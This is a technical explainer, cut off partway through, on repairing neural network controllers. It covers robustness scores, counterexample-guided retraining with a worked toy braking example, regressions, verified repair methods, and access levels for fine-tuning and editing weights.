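# Repairing neural network controllers: retraining on adversarial examples, editing weights, and the limits of black-box access

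## What is a neural controller, and what does it mean to repair one?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's current state and picks its next action. In a neural controller, that part is a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are set during training. Engineers use neural controllers for robot arms, walking robots and self-driving cars, largely because training spares them from working out the control law by hand. But because nobody has written the control law down, engineers can't fix dangerous behaviour by correcting a line of code. Repairing a neural controller means changing the trained network to remove the dangerous behaviour while keeping the rest of its behaviour as close as possible to what it was.

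### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control is a common small example. A car, which the literature calls the ego car, follows a lead car and tries to hold a set speed without getting too close. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a version that serves as one of twelve benchmarks in a friendly competition between verification tools, programs that try to prove things about neural controllers. The network there has five layers of 20 neurons. Every tenth of a second it takes in five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed) and puts out one, an acceleration command. The car does not follow the command at once. Its real acceleration a drifts towards the commanded value c, with a little air drag at speed v:

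da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²

A tenth of a second later the car has moved, the distance has changed, and the network receives new inputs that depend partly on its last output. This is called a closed loop. The network is the controller, or policy, and the physical or simulated system it acts on is the plant. Most papers use π for the policy and f for the plant's dynamics. At step t, the action is a_t = π(s_t) and the next state is s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t). The resulting sequence of states is called a run, or trajectory.

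The project page *Benchmarks*, which documents neural controllers for cruise control and three other plants, describes two usual ways to train a neural controller. In supervised learning, the network learns to imitate recorded runs of an existing controller. In deep reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, and training reinforces the behavior that earned a high reward. Neither method guarantees that the resulting controller is safe.

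### Specifications and their scores

To call a controller unsafe, someone first has to say exactly what safe means. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark the lead car suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must never fall below 10 + 1.4·v, where v is the ego car's speed. At 30 metres per second that is 52 metres. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a longer rule that also caps the speed. With d for the gap and 10 for the fixed margin, it reads:

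□[0,50] ( d ≥ 10 + 1.4·v ∧ v ≤ 30 )

The notation is signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about quantities that change over time. The box means "at every moment from 0 to 50 seconds" and the wedge means "and". A diamond, ◇, means "at some moment", which allows looser rules. For example, the second cruise-control specification in *Benchmarks* lets the gap drop below 12 + 1.4·v as long as it recovers within five seconds.

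A formula like this is true or false of a given run, and for repair that is too little information. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that a yes-or-no verdict treats a value a hair over the limit exactly like one far beyond it. Their space robustness, a reformulation of an earlier measure, replaces the verdict with a number: positive if the run satisfies the rule, negative if it violates it, and larger in size the further the run is from the boundary. The recipe is short. Each inequality scores its own margin, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "always" takes the smallest score over the interval, "eventually" the largest, and "not" flips the sign. For the cruise-control rule this gives

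ρ = min over t of min( d − 10 − 1.4·v, 30 − v )

In an invented run sampled at three moments, the gap is first 60 and the speed 29, so the distance margin is 9.4 and the speed margin is 1. At the second moment, the gap is 52 and the speed 28, so the margins are 2.8 and 2. At the third, the gap is 47 and the speed 27, so the distance margin is 47 − 10 − 37.8 = −0.8. The run's robustness score is the smallest margin at any of the three moments, −0.8.

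Donzé and Maler restate a theorem that explains what the size of the score means. On this run, no disturbance that shifts every margin by less than 0.8 could change the verdict. But the score compares metres with metres per second without converting them to a common scale, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that variables with larger magnitudes can dominate it.

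The run above is a counterexample, meaning an input, starting state or run on which the system violates its specification. Searching for a counterexample is called falsification. In cruise control, the search would cover the lead car's possible accelerations, and a falling robustness score would show that it is getting closer to a violation. The related term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition, where researchers found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a well-trained network misclassify it. For a controller, an adversarial example is an input found by deliberately searching for one that makes the network fail, often by making small changes to a normal input.

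### A controller small enough to check by hand

Even a network of five small layers is too big to follow on paper. A toy braking controller with two hidden units is not. Its only input is the distance x to an obstacle, on a scale from 0 (touching) to 2. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, a function that returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise:

h1 = ReLU(1 − x)

h2 = ReLU(0.5 − x)

y = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + b, with (w1, w2, b) = (1, 0, 0)

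The output y is the brake command. Because w2 is 0, the second unit has no effect for now, and the controller computes y = 1 − x up to a distance of 1 and y = 0 beyond it. The specification requires y to be at least 0.8 for every x up to 0.5.

| Distance x | Brake command y | Margin y − 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no rule here |
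| 1.5 | 0 | no rule here |

Since 1 − x is at least 0.8 only when x is at most 0.2, the controller brakes too weakly at every distance above 0.2, up to and including 0.5. Each of these distances is a counterexample. The controller's robustness score is its worst margin over the range where the rule applies, which is −0.3 at x = 0.5. Changing x from 0.19 to 0.21 is a simple adversarial example, because this small change lowers y from 0.81 to 0.79 and breaks the rule.

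The two hidden units switch off at x = 0.5 and x = 1, and those points divide the input range into three linear regions, in each of which the network computes a single straight line. One of the points is exactly where the rule stops applying, which rarely happens in real networks. The toy example also has no plant. Its rule applies to each command separately, and following it doesn't guarantee safety, because a car that is already going too fast may hit the obstacle even at full braking.

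### Two demands

Setting b to 0.3 makes the toy controller meet its specification everywhere. At x = 0.5 the command is now 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and at closer distances it is higher still. But this is a bad repair, because the car now brakes at 0.3 on an open road. A repair should meet the specification without changing behavior that already worked.

Formal definitions contain both halves. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, ask for a controller that a verifier can certify as safe while it retains as much of the original behaviour as possible. They borrow an idea from chip design, where an engineering change order patches an existing circuit to meet new requirements and keeps most of the old layout. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, make preservation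 a hard constraint. Write S(π) for the set of starting states from which controller π succeeds. The task is then to find a new controller π′ that

- rescues as many of the failing starting states as possible,
- subject to S(π) ⊆ S(π′), so that every start that used to succeed still does.

This problem always has a solution, since the old controller satisfies the constraint. The solution may, of course, be to repair nothing.

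Other definitions are looser. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), which deals with classifiers, requires a repair to bring the rate of violations below a threshold without lowering accuracy on ordinary data by more than a set tolerance. Because accuracy is an average, it can stay the same even when a repair causes regressions, which are inputs or runs that the system handled correctly before the repair and handles wrongly after it. For example, a repair that fixes ten ordinary cases and breaks ten others leaves accuracy unchanged.

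In an example from the slides of Lyu and colleagues, a faulty controller passes four of eight tests. A candidate repair fixes two of the failing tests but breaks one that used to pass, so it passes five. Their search maximises the number of passing tests, so it ranks the repair above the original. If those eight tests were starting states, the constraint of Lu and colleagues would rule the repair out. Whether the repair should be accepted depends on the machine. For a car, the newly broken case could be one that drivers meet every day.

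The word "behaviour" is also ambiguous. The hard constraint above protects successes, whereas Kresse and colleagues try to keep the actions themselves. In the toy example, a repair that raised the command at x = 0.1 from 0.9 to 1.0 would preserve the success but change the action, and a passenger might notice the change.

The evidence that a repair meets its specification varies in strength too. Lyu and colleagues count passes on a finite test suite, so the controller could still fail on untested runs. Kresse and colleagues use "certification" to mean computing a set that contains every state the loop could reach and checking that no state in the set is unsafe. This covers all runs from the chosen starting states. However, the set can include states the loop never reaches, so a controller that fails certification may still be safe.

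Repairing a controller starts from the existing network. Training a new one from scratch is sometimes the right choice, but it isn't repair, because nothing makes the new controller keep the old one's good behaviour. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on making networks forget training data, sorts repair methods into retraining or fine-tuning, changing parameters directly, and attaching patches to the network. Retraining therefore counts as repair when it continues from the old weights, although it can change the controller's behaviour on any input.

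Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, compare local repair with retraining from scratch. They took controllers that had been proved safe and added five new obstacles across four benchmarks, which invalidated the proofs. Local repair restored safety every time, within tens of seconds on average, but reduced the original reward by 16.2%. Retraining failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long on average where it worked. The comparison favours repair by design, since the change was local and the time budget was that of a machine already in service. The results are less informative about controllers with faults scattered across their whole range.

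Another option, runtime action repair, replaces an unsafe action after the controller proposes it and before the machine carries it out. The network does not change, so the fault remains if someone reuses the network elsewhere.

### A ladder of access

Each of these methods requires some form of access, whether to recorded runs, a simulator, the training data or the weights. A carmaker that trained its own network has all of these, while a workshop that bought a sealed unit from a supplier may have access only to its inputs and outputs. The levels of access in between can be roughly ranked.

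| Access | What it allows | On the toy controller |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the deployed controller | Recording whatever inputs happen to arrive, with their outputs | On an open road, x = 1.5 and y = 0, over and over |
| Querying it at will | Choosing any input and seeing the output | Enter x = 0.4, get y = 0.6 |
| Running it in a simulator | Letting it drive a model of the plant from chosen starting states | See whether a command of 0.6 stops the car in time |
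| Fine-tuning it through a provider's service | Sending in training examples while the provider's system updates the weights out of sight | Send in the pair x = 0.4, y = 0.9 and get back a changed controller |
| Holding the training pipeline | Changing the data, reward or training code and training further or afresh | Add examples of hard braking below 0.5 and train again |
| Reading the weights | Analysing the function that the network computes | See (1, 0, 0) and derive that failures begin just above 0.2 |
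| Writing the weights | Setting any weight to any value | Replace (1, 0, 0) with other numbers |

The usual terms are coarser, and papers define them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which covers outside inspections of AI systems in general, defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and study the outputs. White-box access includes weights, internal activations, gradients (how the output responds to small changes in inputs or weights) and fine-tuning. Training data, source code and documentation belong to a separate category, outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and pipeline in white-box access.

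The classification of fine-tuning varies the most between schemes. The 2024 scheme makes it unavailable with ordinary grey-box (partial) access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, as white-box. Its example of fine-tuning through a provider is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes a table that lists the kinds of access one by one, which is safer to use when working out what a particular repair needs.

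Being able to read a controller's weights and being able to change them do not always go together. An engineer may be able to read every weight but not replace any, because the network runs on hardware that nobody can update. Conversely, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which outsiders can run any process they like on a model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy its parameters.

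### Two kinds of black box

Papers on controller repair use "black box" to describe either the plant or the policy. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) use it for a plant whose dynamics f are unknown and can only be executed and observed. They have full access to the policy, and repair it by retraining the network on behaviour that a monitor has flagged. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term for a policy when only its inputs and outputs are visible during operation. They also include networks that nobody can modify.

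The term "black box" also has looser senses. For Corso and colleagues, a system is a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a very large network can qualify even when the engineer has all its weights. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention the common complaint that neural networks are black boxes because nobody understands them. Neither sense implies that anyone lacks access to the network. For repair, black-box access has to be understood in the strict sense, in which the engineer observes the controller's inputs and outputs but can neither read nor change its weights.

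The toy controller shows how the two main senses of "black box" differ. In the setting of Yu and colleagues, an engineer knows that the weights are (1, 0, 0) and may change them, but has to run the car to find out how quickly a brake command of 0.6 slows it. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, an engineer sees only that an input of 0.4 produces an output of 0.6, and could not change w1 even with a complete set of equations for the car.

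## How does retraining on adversarial examples repair a controller, and when does it fail?

The most direct way to repair a neural controller is to train it further on the situations in which it fails. One round of training seldom removes every failure and can create new ones, so engineers usually work in a loop:

1. Search for counterexamples.
2. Work out what the controller should have done in each case.
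3. Mix these corrected examples with older data on which the controller behaves well.
4. Continue training from the current weights on the mixture.
5. Search again, and stop when the search finds no more violations.

This loop is called counterexample-guided repair. Engineers call it adversarial training when they search for the most damaging input they can find.

### The objective

Adversarial training has a standard objective, with one optimisation nested inside another:

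min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( π_θ(s + δ), a\* ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for a recorded input, a\* for the correct action at s, and δ for a change from an allowed set Δ, such as sensor noise of up to 0.02. The loss ℓ measures how far the controller's action is from the correct one, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step searches for the change that makes the loss largest, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

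The formula assumes that a\* is still the correct action after the change. This is reasonable for a camera image in which only the lighting differs. It may be wrong for the toy braking controller, because if the distance to the obstacle really has changed, the right command may have changed too. The formula also scores actions one at a time, whereas a specification usually concerns a whole run. For a closed loop, the matching goal is to raise the worst robustness score ρ over a set S0 of starting states:

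max over θ of min over s0 in S0 of ρ(s0, π_θ)

Finding that minimum exactly is usually out of reach, so the loop works with a finite list of failures instead. Training then minimises a mixed loss:

L(θ) = L_old(θ) + λ · L_repair(θ)

The first term covers the old data, the second covers the corrected failures, and λ sets the balance between them. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, use this loss with λ at 0.5 to repair simulated robot arms that work from camera images. In their preliminary runs, values up to about 0.75 also worked, but larger ones tended to worsen the arms' behaviour in normal conditions. They describe this as consistent with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, explain that repair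 runs into the same problem because all of a controller's behaviours share the same weights, and a change made for one can affect the rest.

### Two rounds on the toy controller

Suppose a search returns a single failure, x = 0.4, where the toy controller brakes at 0.6. The engineer supplies the weakest safe command, 0.8, as the target. To keep the arithmetic short, let training change only the last layer, (w1, w2, b), which starts at (1, 0, 0). At x = 0.4 the hidden units output 0.6 and 0.1, and b multiplies a constant 1, so gradient descent moves the three weights in proportion to (0.6, 0.1, 1). Closing the gap of 0.2 takes a step of

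0.2 / (0.6² + 0.1² + 1²) = 0.2 / 1.37 ≈ 0.146

along that direction. The new weights are about (1.088, 0.015, 0.146). The car now brakes at 0.8 when x = 0.4, as intended. At x = 0.5 it brakes at 0.69, which is still too weak, and on an empty road it brakes at 0.15. Most of the change went into b, which acts at every distance.

A second search finds a failure at x = 0.5. Training on both failures gives (0.622, −0.622, 0.489), and the controller now meets its specification everywhere, but it also brakes at 0.49 on an empty road. A search for violations would not detect this because the specification has no rule for empty roads.

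Including old data in the retraining prevents most of the damage. Suppose the engineer keeps two examples of good behaviour, full braking at x = 0 and no braking at x = 1.5. Fitting these together with the failure at 0.4 gives (1.5, −1, 0), which leaves the command at x = 0.5 slightly too weak. Replacing the example at 0.4 with the one at 0.5 gives (1.6, −1.2, 0), which meets the specification without changing the behaviour on an empty road.

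| Distance x | Original | Failures only, round 1 | Failures only, round 2 | With old data, round 1 | With old data, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Even the best version changes the command at x = 0.8 from 0.2 to 0.32. Adding another old example at 0.8 wouldn't help much, because this network's output can only be a straight line between x = 0.5 and x = 1. With the command fixed at 0 from x = 1 onwards, stronger braking at 0.5 always means stronger braking at 0.8.

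### Searching for failures

The simplest way to find adversarial examples is to run the controller many times and keep the runs with negative robustness scores. *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,000 random simulated runs for each controller it repaired. Random runs work well when failures are common, but falsification guided by the robustness score is more efficient when they are rare.

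An engineer who can read the weights can also use the gradient of the output with respect to the input to find the direction in which a small change does the most damage. In the original toy controller, y falls as x rises, so an attack increases x, as in the earlier step from 0.19 to 0.21. In a closed loop, one bad action may be harmless, so the engineer also has to run the plant to see what happens next.

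Another option is to watch the controller at work. A simple runtime monitor flags a run when it enters an unsafe state, which is often too late to be instructive. As Yu and colleagues point out, a car speeding towards a wall is in trouble well before it hits. Their monitors therefore watch a second network alongside the controller. This network computes a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state and has to meet three conditions:

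- B ≥ 0 at every starting state
- B < 0 at every unsafe state
- dB/dt ≥ −B wherever B ≥ 0

The last condition limits how fast B may fall. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so if B starts at or above zero, it can never drop below zero and the run can never reach an unsafe state. If all three conditions hold everywhere, B proves that the controller is safe. The monitor estimates dB/dt from successive observations and flags any state where a condition fails, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Both networks then train on the flagged states.

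Yu and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. Over 1,000 runs, the simple monitor found 878 violations, and retraining on them raised the safety rate from 93.99% to 96.61%. The barrier monitor found only 548 violations, but retraining on those raised the rate to 99.13%. A version that predicts violations found 146, and retraining on those raised the rate to 99.06%. These results suggest that early warnings are better training examples than crashes.

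The safety rate here is the share of time the drone spends outside the unsafe set, averaged over 50 new runs, not the share of runs without a collision. After the repair, the barrier function still violated its third condition about 9% of the time, so it did not prove that the controller was safe. The researchers don't guarantee correctness, and they recommend the method for controllers that already have a safety rate of at least 90%.

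A large collection of failures can also be repetitive. D'urso and colleagues show this with controllers that succeed at least 90% of the time in normal conditions but only about 30% when the lighting, the background or nearby objects change. To find weaknesses without running the robot, they give the controller a normal and an altered image of the same scene and measure how much its action changes, which they call action drift. Then they choose examples that provoke different kinds of wrong response. In a task where one arm passes a cube to another, retraining on 20 such examples raised average success under altered conditions from 30% to 96%. Retraining on the 20 examples with the largest drift raised it to 74%, and retraining on 20 random ones raised it to 56%.

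The advantage was smaller in a cube-stacking task, where 30 chosen examples gave a success rate of 0.76 and 30 random ones gave 0.60. With many more examples, random choice did best in both tasks. Careful selection therefore matters most when examples are hard to obtain. These success rates are averages across conditions, and after the repair with chosen examples, the rate in the worst condition was only 0.53 for passing the cube and 0.20 for stacking.

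### Supplying the correct action

A failing run doesn't show what the controller should have done instead. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, count this as a drawback of retraining on counterexamples, since someone has to label them and may have to collect more data.

Training on failures without corrections can make a controller worse. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of robot-arm tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid on a box. They fine-tuned two robot controllers on successful runs only, and then trained versions on a mixture of successes and failures, each with the text label "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure". At test time, they asked for success and counted how many of 31 new task instances each controller solved within three attempts.

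| Controller | Successes only | Successes and labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

The numbers are small, but all three fell, and so did success on the instances used for training. Both conditions used the same amount of training, so each failed run replaced a successful one. Xie and colleagues say their results do not isolate the cause. The experiment does show that labeling a run as a failure is a poor substitute for providing the right action.

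Sometimes the right action for an altered image is already recorded. When D'urso and colleagues change only the appearance of a scene, the expert's original action still applies, so they reuse it as the label. This requires no new labeling, but it works only for changes that leave the task the same.

AutoRepair searches for the right action instead. If a car brakes too late and gets too close to the one in front, the method first finds the stretch of the run during which the rule was broken. It then looks for a patch, a short replacement for the controller's commands. The patch must begin no later than the violation, because a later change could not have prevented it. Each patch has a start time, an end time and four values that set its shape. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines candidate patches, simulates each one, and looks for those that raise the robustness score while changing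 the original commands as little as possible. After the patch, the original controller takes over again. If it causes another violation, the search repeats. Once the whole run is safe, its states and commands become training data.

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a driving controller on its own successful retries. The controller had learned by self-play, in which one network drives all the cars in a simulator, and it could drive in styles from cautious to aggressive. Its most common failure was waiting too long for a gap and running out of time. CounterPlay returns to a saved moment before the failure and tries again in five different styles. It accepts a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely, no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road as a result, and the retry succeeds again with fresh random choices. It then trains the network so that, when set to its normal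 style, it acts as it did in the successful retry. The loss has the mixed form given earlier, with ordinary self-play in the first term, the retries in the second, and λ = 0.5.

CounterPlay raised the controller's score from 58.53 to 66.61 out of 100 on 1,000 difficult traffic scenes, each run with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. The same amount of extra self-play without retries raised it only to 58.69. CounterPlay repaired 45.9% of the timeouts, compared with 4.9% for extra self-play. Wei and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The score reached only 59.84 when the retries kept the original driving style, and 61.40 when the network trained on the successful retries by ordinary reinforcement learning instead of imitating them. So the gain depended both on finding a different way to drive and on imitating it directly. Removing the second check of the retries made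 little difference to the score, but it raised the share of collisions that were the controller's fault from 2.57% to 3.1%. Extra self-play had a lower share, 2.17%.

The method's main limit is that it has only five fixed styles to try. If none of them solves a problem, the controller has nothing to learn from. The search found an acceptable retry from 41% of the earlier moments it tried.

Other methods don't need to know the correct action, and instead train the controller with a loss function that penalises bad outcomes. Yu and colleagues penalise each state by how badly it violates the barrier conditions. Majd and colleagues use a model that predicts collisions from a robot's range sensors. Because the model is differentiable, training can calculate how the controller's weights affect the predicted collisions and adjust them. Their loss function also includes a term that keeps the new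 controller's actions close to those of the old one. In a simulated hospital, the share of trips on which the robot reached its goal rose from 68.7% to 98.1%. However, training can't correct a danger that the predictor misses.

### Regressions

Retraining had uneven results in the AutoRepair experiments, which covered three simulated systems: adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a water tank. Each system had two neural controllers. The search usually finds several patches that would make a run safe, so Lyu and colleagues compared choosing the one that only just satisfies the specification, the one closest to the original commands, and a random safe one. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs that were safe.

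| Controller | Before repair | Barely safe patch | Closest patch | Random safe patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Twelve of the eighteen repairs helped and six did harm. In the worst case, the first cruise controller went from 974 safe runs to 760, so at least 214 previously safe runs became unsafe. Every patch in the training data had passed its own simulation, so the damage came from retraining or from how the patches fitted together. Lyu and colleagues name the quality of retraining as one likely factor. Another possible factor is that the search corrects each run separately, so two nearly identical states can receive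 different commands, and the network learns something in between.

Every controller improved under at least one rule, by between 0.4 and 14.2 percentage points. But nobody could have known in advance which rule would work, so an engineer would have to try several and keep some test runs aside for the final check.

Mixing in old data makes regressions less likely but doesn't rule them out. CounterPlay kept 95.1% of the original controller's roughly 5,470 successes, so about 270 turned into failures. Extra self-play lost about 200. In the cube-passing task, retraining on 20 random examples reduced success in normal conditions from 0.96 to 0.80, even though the loss included the original demonstrations. With the 20 chosen examples, success was 0.97.

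Lu and colleagues enforce their preservation constraint at every update. Their method, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), divides the possible starting states into small regions. A verifier tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every point in a region, and the regions that pass become protected. ISAR then takes a failing region and looks for weights that increase

mean of ρ over failing starts + λ · mean of log ρ over protected starts

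The logarithm drops steeply as a score approaches zero, so the formula discourages changes that bring a protected start close to failure. ISAR adds random noise to the weights instead of following gradients. It then simulates runs from 100 sampled starts per region and usually keeps the change if the total goes up. It sometimes accepts a worse total, which helps it escape local optima, but it rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail. After the repair, the verifier checks all the regions again.

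The researchers tried ISAR on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to keep its distance from a pipe, and on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must build up enough speed to climb out of a valley.

| Task and method | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 0 of 141 |
| Underwater vehicle, no protection | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 9 of 141 (6.4%) |
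| Mountain Car, ISAR | 123 of 523 (23.5%) | 0 of 366 |
| Mountain Car, no protection | 189 of 523 (36.1%) | 29 of 366 (7.9%) |

Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions in the first task, but it reduced the number by about a third in the second. Lu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent with the same safeguard. It repaired nothing in either task because, at all three step sizes, every update they found made at least one protected start fail. In their 2025 comparison of ISAR with reinforcement learning, imitation of a planning controller, and runtime correction, only ISAR kept every verified region.

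ISAR's guarantee is narrower than you might expect from its headline figures. A region counts as "repaired" when none of its 100 sampled starts fails any more, but the verifier can't always confirm the repair. For the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose only from 141 to 173. ISAR also doesn't protect regions where sampling found no failures but the verifier couldn't prove success. Mountain Car had eleven such regions before the repair and, judging by the published counts, ten of them contained failures afterwards.

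### New failures after each round

Each round of retraining produces a different function, which may fail in new places, so the loop might never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, provided that the specification is linear. For neural networks, they proved that it can go on forever if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs. Most controllers have bounded inputs because sensors have limited ranges, and the paper does not establish in general whether the loop ends for neural networks with bounded inputs.

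The toy controller shows how a loop can run forever even on a bounded range. Suppose the engineer always keeps the two old examples, and each search returns the midpoint of the distances that still fail. After the repair at 0.4, the failures lie between 0.4 and 0.5, so the next search returns 0.45. A repair there leaves failures between 0.45 and 0.5, and the search returns 0.475. The unsafe range halves each time but never disappears. A search that returned the worst failure, x = 0.5, would end the loop in one round. Aiming for a command of 0.82 instead of 0.8 would also end it, in two rounds.

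In practice, the retraining loop usually ends. Boetius and colleagues found that it did so even with verifiers that stop at the first counterexample they find, and they leave the reason as an open question. The loop's ending guarantees that no counterexamples remain only if the last search was a verifier's proof, since a set of tests can miss some.

Go is a severe test of retraining because an opponent can search for whatever the last round of training missed. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a second program, trained solely to beat KataGo, won even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. The attack steers the game towards a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

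KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They added variations as players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received over a year of this training. One adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, using a trick unrelated to rings in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. The trick works less well when KataGo examines many more positions. A human expert can also copy the new attacks.

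Retraining on known attacks did not make KataGo robust to new ones. However, the seeded games were a small part of its training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a larger share would have worked better. Most controllers face an easier test than KataGo did, because the hazards they meet, such as an obstacle in front of a braking car, aren't chosen to exploit their weaknesses. The Go results matter more where someone might deliberately attack the controller, or where the range of situations is so large that ordinary use will eventually produce failures the search missed.

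The problem also appears in a milder form without an opponent. D'urso and colleagues tried adding training examples of one kind of disturbance, such as distracting objects. The robot then succeeded more often under that kind of disturbance, and sometimes under related ones. But after each of these narrow repairs, it still failed every time in at least one condition.

### The access that retraining needs

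All of these methods have to change the network, but they differ in how much control over training they require and what else they must run.

| Work | What the engineer must be able to run | What the training step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, AutoRepair | The whole system in simulation, with replacement commands in mid-run | Pairs of states and corrected commands, and the original training settings |
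| Yu and colleagues | The plant, from many starting states | Control of the training of both networks, with a special loss |
| Lu and colleagues, ISAR | A simulator, and a verifier that has the plant's equations | Direct changes to the weights |
| Wei and colleagues, CounterPlay | A simulator that can return to saved moments | Control of the training, with a special loss |
| D'urso and colleagues | The controller, on normal and altered images | The original demonstrations and ordinary fine-tuning |
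| Majd and colleagues | A differentiable model that predicts danger | Gradients through the controller |

A provider's fine-tuning service could in principle be enough for AutoRepair or for the method of D'urso and colleagues, because both produce pairs of inputs and correct actions. None of these experiments used such a service. That kind of service would not be enough for ISAR, which changes the weights directly. CounterPlay and the method of Yu and colleagues use special losses, so they would need a service that lets customers define their own loss.

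An engineer who no longer has the original training data can partly replace it by running the old controller on ordinary inputs and recording its actions. These recordings serve as examples of the behaviour to keep, like the two old examples in the toy repair. A simulator is harder to replace. AutoRepair's experiments took about 480 hours on 20 cloud machines, mostly to test patches in simulation, and running that many tests on real cars or drones would cause too many crashes to be practical.

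AutoRepair searches for failures and patches using only the signals that pass between the controller and the rest of the system. Someone with a good simulator and only black-box access to the controller could therefore produce corrected examples but could not retrain the controller on them.

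## How can weights be edited so that the fix is proved correct?

In provable repair, an engineer who can read and write the weights turns the specification into a set of inequalities, with the weights as the unknowns, and has a solver find weights that satisfy them all. The result comes with a proof that it meets those inequalities. Retraining, by contrast, adjusts the weights to lower a loss, and someone then has to test whether the failures are gone.

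For a whole network, the inequalities are usually too hard to solve. Provable methods therefore restrict what a repair may change, and every restriction has drawbacks.

### Why changing one layer gives a linear program

The toy braking controller computes y = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + b. At x = 0.4 its hidden units output 0.6 and 0.1, whatever the last-layer weights are. The demand for a brake command of at least 0.8 at that distance is therefore

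0.6·w1 + 0.1·w2 + b ≥ 0.8

The unknowns are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, so the inequality is linear. The objective of changing the weights as little as possible can also be linear, if the change is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one. Minimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities is a linear program. Solvers handle these in polynomial time and return either the best solution or a proof that none exists. Gradient descent never provides such a proof, so when fine-tuning fails, the repair may be impossible or the learning rate may have been wrong.

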